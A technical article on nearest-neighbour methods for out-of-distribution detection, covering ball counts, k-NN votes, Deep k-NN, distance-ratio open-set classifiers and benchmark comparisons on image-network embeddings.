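Embeddings with 512 coordinates may vary in fewer than 512 independent directions. The number of directions in which they vary is their intrinsic dimension, and it determines how fast a ball empties as its radius shrinks. Suppose the 50,000 training points lie on a flat square with sides of length 1 inside a 512-dimensional space. The other 510 coordinates are the same for every point and add nothing to the distances, so an input in the interior of the square still has an expected 1,570 or so neighbours within 0.1.

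In this case an empty ball is good evidence that an input is OOD, because almost no input on the square has an empty ball by chance. An input at height h above the square has neighbours only within a disc of radius √(r² − h²) on the square. At a height of 0.06 it has about 1,000 expected neighbours, and above 0.1 it has none.

A small amount of noise can empty a fixed-radius ball. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 shifts every point, including the new input, in each of the other 510 coordinates. The noise alone separates two points by about 0.01 × √(2 × 510) ≈ 0.32, so nearly every ball of radius 0.1 is empty. A radius of 0.335 would restore roughly the original count. The intrinsic dimension is still close to two at large scales, but at the scale of the original radius the data behave as if they had hundreds of dimensions.

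Chen and Shah use a condition that expresses the same idea without reference to coordinates. They call a part of the data well covered if P(B) ≥ p_min r^d for every radius r up to some limit, where p_min and d are positive constants. For data on a smooth surface, d can be the dimension of the surface. Substituting this into the formula for an empty ball gives

Pr(N_r(x) = 0) ≤ e^(−n p_min r^d),

so halving the radius requires 2^d times as much data to keep the same bound. Pestov defines intrinsic dimension differently, through concentration itself. Take any region that contains at least half the probability and widen it by ε, with distances scaled so that the average distance between two points stays constant. The intrinsic dimension is d if the probability left outside is at most e^(−cε²d) for some positive constant c.

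### Too few neighbours as a source of prediction error

Empty balls also cause trouble for methods that predict from neighbours. Fixed-radius regression predicts a number for an input by averaging the labels of the training points in its ball. Chen and Shah identify three ways it can fail. The labels may be so noisy that their average is far from its expected value, the radius may be so large that the average includes points with quite different labels, or too few training points may land in the ball, which Chen and Shah define as at most half the expected number. The first two problems have counterparts in k-NN regression, but the third does not.

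The ball count follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability P(B). A standard bound on its lower tail shows that the count is at most half its expected value with probability no greater than e^(−nP(B)/8). To keep this below δ/2, Chen and Shah require

n ≥ (8 / P(B)) · log(2/δ).

For a ball of radius 0.04 in group B and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 37,000 training points, roughly 3,700 of them in group B. Only an eighth as many training points are needed to avoid an empty ball with the same probability.

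Chen and Shah's guarantee for k-NN regression is almost identical to the one for fixed-radius regression, so the third failure does not mean that the fixed-radius method needs much more data. The k-NN guarantee has the same requirement on n, which in this case keeps the k nearest neighbours from being too far away. Where samples are sparse, a fixed-radius method has too few labels to average, while k-NN averages labels from points that may not resemble the input.

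Both guarantees apply only to inputs in the support of the training distribution, meaning inputs around which every ball, however small, has positive probability. In the running example, P(B) is zero at 5, so the required n is infinite. The theorems therefore describe how well the methods work when samples are sparse, and guarantee nothing about OOD inputs.

Chen and Shah set the prediction to 0 when the ball is empty, to make the mathematics consistent. This can be a poor choice in practice. If all labels lie between 90 and 100, an average of any of them is off by at most 10, but a default of 0 can be off by 100. Chen and Shah say it would be better to report that there are no neighbours.

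### What software does with an empty ball

A program that classifies inputs by a vote among the neighbours in a ball needs a rule for inputs with no neighbours. By default, the *RadiusNeighborsClassifier* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, raises an error if any input in a batch has none. The user can instead specify a label for such inputs or choose the most frequent label in the training set. If the specified label is not one of the training labels, the program issues a warning and sets all class probabilities for those inputs to zero.

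Assigning the most frequent label to a query with an empty ball hides the fact that the ball is empty. If the labels in the running example are the group names and r = 0.04, the queries at 15.05 and 5 would both get the label A. This is wrong for 15.05, since the nearest training points on both sides belong to B, and it makes the OOD input at 5 look like an ordinary member of the largest class.

*Radius Neighbors*, a classifier in the PHP library Rubix ML, gives inputs without neighbours a separate label, by default a question mark. Its documentation therefore calls it a "quasi-anomaly detector". The label shows that the ball was empty, but not which of the two causes applies.

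An empty ball also causes problems for programs that average over the ball, because the average of no values is 0/0. Standard floating-point arithmetic represents this as NaN ("not a number"), and testing whether NaN is greater than a threshold always returns false. Suppose a detector scores an input by its mean distance to the training points in its ball, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Without a separate check for empty balls, the detector would accept every input with no neighbours within the radius. A plain count of the points in the ball avoids this, since zero is a valid count.

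### Gaussian weights instead of a sharp edge

A Gaussian kernel replaces the ball's sharp edge with weights that decrease smoothly with distance. A training point at distance d from the input gets the weight e^(−d²/(2h²)), where the bandwidth h takes the place of the radius. The score is the sum of all the weights. In exact arithmetic every weight is positive, so the score is never zero.

With h = 0.04, the sum is about 90 at 0.5 and 0.92 at 15.05. The query in group B therefore gets a clearly positive score, although its ball of radius 0.04 was empty. At 5, the nearest training point is 100 bandwidths away and the sum is about 10^(−2171). The smallest positive number in the usual 64-bit format is about 5 × 10^(−324), so a computer rounds every weight to zero. Chen and Shah mention this possibility and also use 100 standard deviations as their example. Rounding to zero begins at about 39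 bandwidths in 64-bit arithmetic and at about 14 in the 32-bit format often used for embeddings. All inputs farther than that from every training point tie at zero, as they do with a ball count.

A program can avoid the rounding by computing the logarithm of the sum without first computing the individual weights. Far from the data, the result is close to −d²/(2h²), where d is the distance to the nearest training point. At a distance of 5, this is about −5,000. The score ranks distant inputs correctly, but it depends almost entirely on that one distance and reflects little of how many training points lie in that direction.

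The same problem affects predictions. Kernel regression divides each weight by the total before averaging the labels, so the size of the prediction doesn't show that all the weights were tiny. For an input at 5, the training point at 1 receives about 94% of the total weight in exact arithmetic. The prediction is almost entirely that point's label, even though the point is 100 bandwidths away.

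## Why k-NN always returns neighbours

A k-NN search sorts the training points by their distance from the input and returns the first k, so it returns k neighbours for any input as long as the training set has at least k points. This does no harm in a detector like Sun and colleagues', which bases its score on the distance to those neighbours. But many methods use only the neighbours' labels, which do not indicate how far away the neighbours are.

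### Label votes far from the data

Suppose the labels in the running example are the group names, and a classifier takes a majority vote among the k = 5 nearest training points. For the query at 5, the nearest points are the last five in group A, at distances from 4 to 4.004, so the vote for A is unanimous. The query at 0.5 also gets five votes for A, from points within 0.0022. The votes alone therefore don't distinguish a typical member of A from an input four units outside the group.

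A larger k does not help. For the query at 5, every point of A is less than 5 away and the nearest point of B is exactly 5 away, so the vote stays unanimous for every k up to 900. With k = 5, the neighbours' labels differ only for inputs between about 5.498 and 5.7, roughly 2% of the gap between the groups. Any input to the left of A or to the right of B gets a unanimous vote, however far away it is.

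A common refinement gives nearer neighbours more say, by weighting each vote by the inverse of its distance d_i. Class c then gets the share

p_c(x) = (sum of 1/d_i over neighbours with label c) / (sum of 1/d_i over all k neighbours).

As in kernel regression, dividing by the total weight removes any sign of how small the weights are. If all the neighbours have the same label, that label's share is therefore 1 at any distance. If the labels are mixed, multiplying every distance by a thousand leaves the shares unchanged.

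Far from the data, the weights also become nearly equal. Let D be the largest distance between any two training points. By the triangle inequality, no neighbour is farther from x than r_1(x) + D, so the largest weight is at most 1 + D/r_1(x) times the smallest. This factor tends to 1 as x moves away from the data, so the weighted vote approaches a plain one. For the query at 5, the weights range only from 0.2497 to 0.25.

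The sum of the weights before normalisation does reflect distance. It is about 57 at 15.05, 25 at 1.2 and 1.2 at 5. Dividing k by this sum gives the harmonic mean of the distances, so a threshold on the sum would be equivalent to a threshold on that mean.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) look for evidence that an input is unfamiliar using only the labels of its neighbours in each layer of a network. They run all the training examples through the trained network and store each layer's output. For a new input x, they find the k training examples whose outputs at each layer have the highest cosine similarity to x's. Because early layers can have tens of thousands of outputs, they use an approximate search that first collects likely candidates.

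Their method then counts the neighbours whose labels disagree with each candidate label j, over all layers. This count is the nonconformity α(x, j). To judge whether a count is unusually high, Papernot and McDaniel compute the same quantity for a calibration set of labelled examples that they kept out of training, using each example's true label. The support for label j is

p_j(x) = share of calibration examples with nonconformity of at least α(x, j).

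The label with the most support is the prediction, and its support is the prediction's credibility. A separate confidence score is 1 minus the support for the second-ranked label.

Suppose the network has four layers and k = 75, so an image has 300 neighbours. If 40 of them have labels other than 7, and 450 of 750 calibration examples have at least 40 disagreeing neighbours, the support for 7 is 0.6. If no other digit has support above 0.01, the prediction is 7 with a credibility of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.99.

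Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers), using 75 neighbours and 750 calibration examples. Its classification accuracy was close to the plain network's, at 99.1% compared with 99.2% on MNIST and 90.9% compared with 90.6% on SVHN. For OOD inputs, they used images from another data set or test images rotated by 45 degrees.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
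|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Credibility is lower in every row, but the two columns are on different scales: with ten classes, the largest softmax share is always at least 10%, while credibility can fall to zero. The means also do not show how many OOD inputs a detector would catch at a given false-alarm rate. On SVHN, the credibility of ordinary test images was spread over much of the range, so a threshold high enough to catch most OOD inputs could also flag many ordinary images.

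### When labels reveal an unfamiliar input

Deep k-NN fails completely on the number line when position is the only layer and k = 5. Every ID input has five neighbours from its own group, so all the calibration examples have a nonconformity of 0. The query at 5 also has a nonconformity of 0 for label A, which gives A full support, and a nonconformity of 5 for label B, which gives B none. The query's credibility and confidence are therefore both 1, the highest possible value.

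The low credibility in the image tests must therefore come from neighbours with different labels, either within a layer or between layers. An unfamiliar image can resemble one class in its simple features and another in its more abstract ones. In a traffic-sign network, Papernot and McDaniel found that neighbours had more varied labels in the early layers than in the later ones. To get full credibility, an OOD image has to land among examples of a single class at almost every layer, which is harder than landing among them at just one. This can still happen, and Li and colleagues found dogs among the embeddings of cats, which suggests that the last layers may offer little protection.

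The neighbours' labels can also disagree for familiar inputs, just as softmax confidence can be low for a blurred photograph of a known class. Papernot and McDaniel describe an input with low credibility as either ambiguous or adversarial. Flagging both kinds may be useful in a system that asks a person for help, but high credibility does not show that the input is close to any training example.

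Showing the neighbours to a person can recover some of the information that the vote discards. Papernot and McDaniel repeated an earlier experiment in which an ImageNet network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten nearest training images in that class all showed basketball players. When the researchers cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class showed tennis players on green backgrounds like the one in the photograph. The researchers suggest that the ball had contributed to the first label. A person looking at either set of neighbours could see that they show the wrong sport, even though the network found neighbours both times.

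Papernot and McDaniel also proposed the method as a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. Most of those they tried got low credibility. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) tested the method on handwritten digits against a stronger attacker, who knows the training set and the network's parameters. Small alterations could still mislead the classifier. A credibility threshold missed many of the altered images and rejected enough clean ones to reduce accuracy noticeably. Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility more robust than softmax confidence. They tested only deliberate manipulation, so their results do not settle how well the method detects ordinary OOD inputs.

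### Capping the distance

The simplest fix is to set a maximum distance R. The search still finds the k nearest points, but the classifier ignores any farther than R and abstains if none remain. The number of points that vote is the smaller of k and N_R(x), the number of training points within R of the input x. In a dense region this is the usual k-NN vote, and in a sparse one it is a vote among all the points in the ball of radius R around x.

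With k = 5 and R = 0.25, the query at 5 has no neighbours left, so the classifier abstains. The queries at 0.5, 15.05 and 1.2 keep all five. Reducing R to 0.1 removes every neighbour of the query at 1.2 and leaves two for the query at 15.05, which is enough for a vote.

A stricter version abstains unless all k neighbours are within R, which is equivalent to requiring at least k training points in the ball. With k = 5 and R = 0.1, it would reject every input in group B, because none of them has more than three training points that close. Requiring only one neighbour within R avoids this, but then a single stray training point is enough for the rule to accept any input within R of it.

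A cap therefore gives k-NN the ability to report that nothing is near, along with the difficulties of a fixed radius.

### Comparing distances to two classes

Júnior, de Souza and colleagues (2017), in *Nearest Neighbors Distance Ratio Open-Set Classifier*, use a ratio of distances instead of a cap. Geng and Chen (2018), in *Collective Decision for Open Set Recognition*, set out the rule. Let u_1 be the training point nearest to x, and u_2 the nearest training point from any other class. The classifier computes

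v(x) = d(x, u_1) / d(x, u_2)

and gives x the label of u_1 if v(x) is at most a threshold σ between 0 and 1. Otherwise it labels x unknown.

The ratio is never greater than 1, because u_1 is the nearest point of all. To see what happens far away, let D again be the largest distance between two training points. The triangle inequality gives d(x, u_2) ≤ d(x, u_1) + D, and hence

v(x) ≥ d(x, u_1) / (d(x, u_1) + D).

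The right-hand side approaches 1 as d(x, u_1) grows, so v(x) does too. The rule therefore always rejects an input whose nearest training point is farther away than σD/(1 − σ), whereas a vote among neighbours can accept an input at any distance from the training data.

The table adds two distant queries to the four in the running example.

| Query | Distance to nearest point | Distance to nearest point of the other group | Ratio |
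|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 15.05 | 0.05 | 14.05 | 0.004 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 5.1 | 24 | 0.21 |
| 500 | 480.1 | 499 | 0.96 |

With σ = 0.5, the rule rejects the query at 5 but accepts the one at 25, which is farther from the training data. The ratio is high in the gap because both groups are about equally far away, but it rises only slowly past the end of B. The rule accepts inputs from about −10 to 4 and from 7 to 38.8.

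*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (Geng, Huang and Chen, 2018) describes this problem as open space risk, the risk of giving a known label to an input far from the known data. It expresses this risk as the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. If we count everything outside the spans of A and B as open space, the share is about 76% for the ratio rule with σ = 0.5 and about 8% for a cap of R = 0.25 on the distance to the nearest neighbour. An ordinary vote accepts the whole line, so its share tends to 100% as we measure it over longer stretches.

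Lowering the threshold to σ = 0.02 makes the rule also reject 1.2 and 25, with no false alarms. This works because the groups are far apart, which keeps the ratios of ID inputs small. If two classes touched, inputs near their border would be almost equally far from both and have ratios close to 1, so a low threshold would reject them. Geng and Chen note that Júnior and colleagues found a threshold on the ratio to work better than one on the distances themselves, but that its value is still chosen empirically, without information about the unknown classes. The rule also needs at least two labelled classes.

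The method needs the ratio to deal with inputs far from the training data. According to *2018 10 IR NNDR* (2018), a set of reading notes on the same paper, an alternative version in the paper checks only whether the two nearest neighbours have the same label, and cannot deal with such inputs. At 5, both neighbours belong to A, so this check would pass.

Geng and Chen point out that the ratio rule can still accept an unknown class that lies near a known one, and that the rule is sensitive to outliers because it relies on two training points. Suppose the training set also contains a stray point at 5.1 labelled B. The query at 5 is now 0.1 from a point of B and 4 from the nearest point of A. Its ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.025, and with σ = 0.5 the classifier accepts it as B.

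Steyn and colleagues addressed the outlier problem in 2023 with KOSNN, which *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (Feng and Pasquali, 2024) describes and extends. KOSNN takes the majority label of the K nearest neighbours. It then divides the average distance to those neighbours by the average distance to the K nearest points with any other label. With K = 5, the stray point changes the ratio at x = 5 only from 0.770 to 0.778. The ratio still approaches 1 far from the data, because all distances in both averages lie between r_1(x) and r_1(x) + D.

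KOSNN also replaces the fixed threshold with an estimate of how rare a ratio is among known classes. It takes the training ratios above a high level t and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it, a technique from extreme value theory. The probability that a ratio R from a known class exceeds a value r above t is then approximately

P(R > r) ≈ P(R > t) · (1 − (r − t)/τ)^(−1/γ),

where the fit determines τ > 0 and γ < 0. An input counts as unknown if the probability for its ratio is less than a chosen α. This α is the intended false-alarm rate, which is easier to interpret than σ, though it is only as accurate as the fitted curve.

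Feng and Pasquali compared the two rules on simulated points in a plane, with three known clusters and four unknown ones. They tried each rule with Euclidean distance and with a distance learned from a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The learned distance gives more weight to the coordinates that help separate the known classes.

| Rule and distance | Unknown points recognised | Accuracy on known classes |
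|---|---|---|
| Two-point ratio, Euclidean | 50.9% | 98.6% |
| KOSNN, Euclidean | 77.5% | 96.6% |
| Two-point ratio, learned | 76.8% | 98.6% |
| KOSNN, learned | 93.0% | 95.9% |

Changing the distance helped the two-point rule about as much as averaging did, with no loss of accuracy on the known classes. These results come from one simulated two-dimensional data set, so they are weak evidence about embeddings with hundreds of coordinates.

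Supplying examples from outside the known classes can also improve the ratio. *LORD* (2023) compares three ways of using such background examples in the two-point rule: as one extra class, as many separate classes, or only in the distance ratio and not in the choice of label. The results were nearly identical. In the running example, a background point at 25 would make the rule reject inputs near 25 but would not affect inputs near −5.

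### A simulator that needs neighbours

In some applications, an empty neighbourhood would be a nuisance. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses k-NN to build a simulator for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. How well the agent learns depends on hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that someone has to choose beforehand. Trying bad settings on a real water treatment plant could be expensive or dangerous, so Zhao and colleagues try them in the simulator, which they build from a log of past operation and call a calibration model.

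The log records the state of the system at each step, the action taken, the reward and the next state. When the agent takes an action in the simulator, the program looks up the k most similar state-action pairs in the log, with k = 3 by default. It picks one of them at random, favouring closer ones, and returns the reward and next state that followed it. The next state is therefore always one that occurred. A neural network that predicts each state from the last can drift into impossible states over the thousands of steps the agent may take, and a model that averages between logged states could put the agent inside a wall.

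Similarity depends on the distance used, as it does in a detector. Two positions on opposite sides of a wall may be close in a straight line but many steps apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a network to give similar embeddings to states that follow one another in the log, and measure distances between the embeddings.

This simulator picks neighbour i with a probability proportional to 1 − d_i/(d_1 + ... + d_k). Like a normalised vote, this probability does not change if all the distances grow by the same factor, so even this simulator has a distance cap. If the nearest logged pair is beyond the cap, the simulator ends the episode and gives the agent a default return equal to the lowest in the log. This discourages the agent from repeating actions whose consequences are not in the log.

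Zhao and colleagues tested the simulator on two standard control problems, Acrobot and Puddle World, with logs of 5,000 steps from a near-optimal controller. Searching in the simulator led to the same hyperparameters as searching in the real environment would have. Using a neural-network simulator often led to poor ones. With logs from a less skilled controller, 500 steps were enough.

The method failed on Cartpole, where the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. A near-optimal controller rarely drops the pole, so its log contained almost no falls. The simulator never produced a fall, and most hyperparameters looked excellent. A log of random actions contained many falls but no long periods of balancing, and the hyperparameters selected from it also performed poorly.

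## How k-NN distance performs on neural-network embeddings

A detector that scores an input by its k-NN distance ignores the neighbours' labels, so it avoids the weaknesses of a label vote. Its performance depends mostly on the embedding. In 2022 Sun and colleagues reported strong results for this detector on photographs. Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are less favourable, especially for OOD images that resemble the training classes.

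### The detector and its main rival

For their CIFAR-10 tests, Sun and colleagues used ResNet-18, a common image network whose penultimate layer outputs 512 numbers. They stored the scaled embeddings of all 50,000 training images and set k = 50. A new image's score is therefore the distance from its scaled embedding to the 50th nearest stored one. If 10,000 ID images were held out of training, the 95% threshold would be their 9,500th smallest score.

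The main alternative in these tests was Mahalanobis distance, which summarises each class by its mean and assumes that the embeddings form an ellipsoidal cloud around it. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption statistically and rejected it for every class at the 5% level. The k-NN distance assumes no particular shape, but the detector must store the training embeddings. For ImageNet, these take up about 10 gigabytes, with 2,048 features for each of about 1.3 million training images.

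### What scaling to unit length does

Scaling places every embedding on a sphere of radius 1, so the distance between two embeddings depends only on the angle between them and is at most 2. In a ResNet, the penultimate features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. The angle between two embeddings is therefore at most 90 degrees, which limits the distance to about 1.41.

The detector hardly works without scaling. In an ImageNet test, Sun and colleagues found that scaling improved average FPR95 by 61.05%, to 38.47%. Whether that improvement is relative or in percentage points, the average without scaling must have been about 99%, which is worse than the 95% expected from random scores.

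Scaling feature vectors to unit length helps k-NN distance because ID images tend to produce longer vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when the angle between them is small. Suppose two ID vectors of length 10 form an angle of 60°, which puts them 10 apart. An OOD vector of length 5 at an angle of 70° to one of them is only 9.5 away from it, closer than the other ID vector. After scaling, the OOD vector is 1.15 away and the other ID vector is 1.00 away, so the ID vector is closer.

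Scaling embeddings to unit length also removes the guarantee that distance grows far from the data. Hein and colleagues' argument about ReLU networks applies to the penultimate features as well as to the logits. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the features eventually take the form αa + b, where a and b are fixed vectors. If a is not zero, the unscaled features move away from the training data without limit, while the scaled features approach a/‖a‖. If that direction lies among the training embeddings, the detector accepts the input however large α becomes. Images cannot be scaled up indefinitely, but other kinds of input might be.

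### The CIFAR-10 results of 2022

Sun and colleagues compared k-NN with Mahalanobis distance on two versions of the network, one with ordinary classification training and one with supervised contrastive training, which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The OOD images came from one collection of house numbers, one of textures and three of scenes. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

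| OOD images | k-NN, ordinary | Mahalanobis, ordinary | k-NN, contrastive | Mahalanobis, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 27.97 | 9.24 | 2.42 | 1.51 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 18.50 | 67.73 | 1.78 | 6.09 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 24.68 | 6.02 | 20.06 | 33.60 |
| Textures | 26.74 | 23.21 | 8.09 | 12.98 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 47.84 | 83.50 | 23.02 | 28.41 |
| Average | 29.15 | 37.94 | 11.07 | 16.52 |

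On the ordinary network, k-NN did worse than Mahalanobis distance on three of the five collections. It had the better average because Mahalanobis distance did very badly on LSUN and Places365. k-NN did not have the lowest FPR95 on any of the five. The energy score, which is computed from the logits, did better than k-NN on LSUN (10.19%) and Places365 (42.77%). GODIN, which changes how the network is trained, averaged 29.82%, almost the same as k-NN. The advantage of k-NN here is that it had no very bad result, which is useful when an operator does not know what kind of OOD input to expect.

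On CIFAR-10, the training method mattered more than the distance measure. With k-NN, contrastive training lowered the average acceptance rate for out-of-distribution images by 18 percentage points. Replacing Mahalanobis distance with k-NN lowered that rate by 9 points on the ordinary network and 5 on the contrastive one. Even with contrastive training, k-NN accepted 38.83% of images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are closer to those of CIFAR-10, and Mahalanobis distance accepted 45.50%.

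### The ImageNet results of 2022

The ImageNet tests used a larger network, ResNet-50, with k = 1,000. The table again gives FPR95 in per cent. It includes ODIN, a method that slightly changes the input and softens the softmax before reading off the confidence.

| OOD images | k-NN, ordinary | ODIN, ordinary | Mahalanobis, ordinary | k-NN, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 59.77 | 47.66 | 97.00 | 30.18 |
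| SUN (scenes) | 68.88 | 60.15 | 98.50 | 48.99 |
| Places (scenes) | 78.15 | 67.89 | 98.40 | 59.15 |
| Textures | 10.90 | 50.23 | 55.80 | 15.55 |

On the ordinary network, k-NN had an average false-positive rate of about 54.5%, slightly better than ODIN's 56.48%. That lead comes entirely from the textures, since ODIN did better on the other three collections. ODIN also had a higher average AUROC, at 85.41% against 84.37%. Contrastive training lowered k-NN's average false-positive rate to 38.47%, compared with 63.24% for Mahalanobis distance on the same contrastive network. Sun and colleagues think Mahalanobis distance does worse because its assumption about the shape of each class becomes less plausible with 1,000 classes.

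### Which settings mattered

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k from 1 to 5,000 on the contrastive ImageNet network and found that 1,000 worked best with the full training set. With a random 1% of the training images, the best k was 10, and average FPR95 rose only from 38.47% to 39.18%.

Both results fit the density formula. The k-NN distance depends mainly on k/n, the share of the training set that the neighbourhood holds, which is the same for 10 neighbours in 1% of the training set as for 1,000 in the full set. A smaller k makes the density estimate noisier, with a typical relative error of 1/√k, or 32% for k = 10 and 3% for k = 1,000. But in d dimensions the density depends on the d-th power of the distance, so the relative error in the distance is smaller by a factor of about d. If the embeddings had an intrinsic dimension of 20, the distance would be off by only 1.6% with k =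 10.

Using the average distance to the first k neighbours instead of the distance to the k-th made little difference when each version used its own best k. The choice of layer had more effect. Contrastive training adds a small network with 128 outputs after the penultimate layer, and distances between those outputs gave worse results than distances in the penultimate layer on every OOD collection. Sun and colleagues suggest that the smaller layer preserves less information. Capping unusually large activations, a technique called ReAct, lowered average FPR95 from 38.47% to 26.45%, because OOD images can produce very high values in a few features.

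### Where k-NN stands in later comparisons

The 2022 tests mostly used OOD images that look quite different from the training data. The OpenOOD benchmark separates these "far" images from "near" ones, which show new classes similar to the known ones. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) used OpenOOD to compare several detectors on ordinary ResNets in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. The table gives AUROC in per cent. ImageNet-200 is a version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

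| Training data | OOD images | k-NN | Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence | Bounding boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 92.96 | 89.72 | 90.73 | 95.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 82.40 | 69.39 | 77.76 | 87.55 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 93.16 | 74.72 | 90.13 | 95.07 |
| ImageNet | Far | 90.18 | 74.25 | 85.23 | 95.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.64 | 84.20 | 88.03 | 90.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.18 | 58.69 | 80.27 | 80.26 |
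| ImageNet-200 | Near | 81.57 | 61.93 | 83.34 | 84.09 |
| ImageNet | Near | 71.10 | 55.44 | 76.02 | 77.90 |

k-NN beats softmax confidence on far images for all four training sets, but on near images it does so only for CIFAR-10, and for ImageNet it is five points worse. An operator who mainly expects new classes similar to the known ones may therefore gain nothing by using k-NN instead of softmax confidence, the simplest check available. k-NN is also not the best detector for far images. On ImageNet, SCALE, which adjusts activations before the network computes the logits, reached 96.53%.

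The bounding-box method stores less than k-NN but more than Mahalanobis distance. It groups the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of each monitored feature in each cluster. These limits define a box. A new image's score is the sum of how far its features lie outside the closest box. The version in the table averages this score over the classes, weighted by the network's class probabilities. The number of clusters in a class is the square root of its number of images, so for CIFAR-10 the method needs about 700 boxes, compared with 50,000 stored embeddings for k-NN.

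The box method outperforms k-NN mostly because of the features it uses. When Yahiaoui and colleagues tested a simpler version that used only penultimate-layer features, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 92.52% for far images and 90.04% for near ones, slightly below k-NN. Adding features from the last two convolutional layers raised the far-image AUROC to 94.47%. On CIFAR-100, the added layers raised the AUROC for far images but lowered it for near ones from 79.62% to 77.45%.

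The evidence conflicts on transformers, a newer type of image network. Sun and colleagues tested ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on ImageNet, and found that k-NN had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis distance on all four OOD collections. Yahiaoui and colleagues tested the same architecture and found that Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC, at 92.60% against 90.81% for far images and 79.04% against 74.11% for near ones. It also did better on Swin-T, another transformer. The two papers used different OOD images and metrics, and probably differently trained weights, so it is unclear which difference explains the reversal.

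#### Collecting OOD examples during use

*OODD* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends k-NN with a second store of embeddings, in which the detector, while in use, keeps those of the most unfamiliar inputs it has seen so far. It scores a new input by its cosine similarity to the k-th nearest training embedding, minus its similarity to the fifth nearest embedding in the second store. The paper's k-NN figures on OpenOOD are identical to those in the table, so they are not a second test of k-NN.

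Suppose a blurred ID image and an OOD image both have a similarity of 0.80 to their k-th training neighbour, so plain k-NN cannot separate them. If their similarities to the second store are 0.70 and 0.95, subtracting these gives the ID image a new score of 0.10 and the OOD image a lower one of −0.15.

With CIFAR-100 as the training data, this method reduced FPR95 for far images from 53.65% to 24.74%. Near images improved much less, from 61.22% to 56.98%, and on CIFAR-10 their FPR95 rose slightly. Unlike plain k-NN, the extended detector learns from the test inputs, so the two are not directly comparable. It probably benefits when many OOD test images come from the same source and resemble one another. When OOD inputs are rare and varied, more of the second store may consist of ID inputs. Yang and colleagues found that making the store too large worsened detection because more ID inputs entered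 it.

#### Compact classes and a weaker encoder

Contrastive training makes classes more compact, and Sun and colleagues consider compactness important to the success of k-NN. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, argues that classes can become too compact. Ray studied centre loss, a training penalty that pulls each embedding towards the mean of its class. Average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.9366 with the penalty and 0.9483 without it.

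This experiment is weak evidence about k-NN. The detector combined Mahalanobis distance with other signals. Its final stage was trained on house numbers and random noise, which were also among the test sources, although the test used different house-number images. Each figure comes from a single run. Five runs with centre loss had a standard deviation of 0.0085, so a gap of 0.0117 between two runs could easily be chance.

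In the same study, plain k-NN on an ordinary ResNet-18 had an average AUROC of 0.8967, compared with 0.6790 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.8665 for softmax confidence. As with the textures in the ImageNet tests, much of this lead came from one easy collection, random noise, on which k-NN scored 0.9911. On house numbers it scored 0.8503, slightly below softmax confidence at 0.8593. The network classified only 87% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 95% for the networks in OpenOOD, so the absolute figures in Ray's study are not comparable with the benchmark's.

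#### Small training sets

A small training set can weaken k-NN detection in two ways, because the network learns poorer features and the detector has fewer neighbours to compare with. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on 500 to 5,000 images. They measured k-NN distance between unscaled logits, so their results do not directly test Sun and colleagues' detector.

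On handwritten digits, k-NN did much better than softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread across the classes. Averaged over four OOD collections, k-NN had an AUROC of 86% with 500 training images, 85% with 1,000 and 92% with 5,000, while softmax entropy had 47%, 73% and 79%. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a network pretrained on ImageNet, softmax entropy did better, with 90.47% compared with 81.80% for k-NN.

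Raina and Schmah recovered most of this loss by using the training labels. Their modified score adds the k-NN distance within the closest class and subtracts the average k-NN distance within the other classes, so it also rises for inputs that are about equally far from several classes. It reached 90.28% on CIFAR-10. They also tried averaging the logits over 500 networks drawn from a Bayesian model, which represents uncertainty about the network's weights. This made little difference to plain k-NN, raising its AUROC from 85.37% to 86.51% with 1,000 digits and lowering it from 81.80% to 81.25% on CIFAR-10.

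### What the encoder has already lost

An encoder is the part of the network that turns an input into an embedding. If it gives an OOD input x′ the same embedding as an ID input x, then x′ and x are the same distance from every training point, so they have the same ball count for every r and the same k-NN distance for every k. No neighbourhood rule can separate them, even with more training data processed by the same encoder.

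Usually the embeddings overlap without coinciding, and the overlap sets a limit on any detector that uses only the embedding. Let TV be the total variation distance between the ID and OOD embeddings, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one region. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs accepts every embedding in some region, and that region contains at least 95% − TV of the OOD inputs. Hence

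FPR95 ≥ 0.95 − TV.

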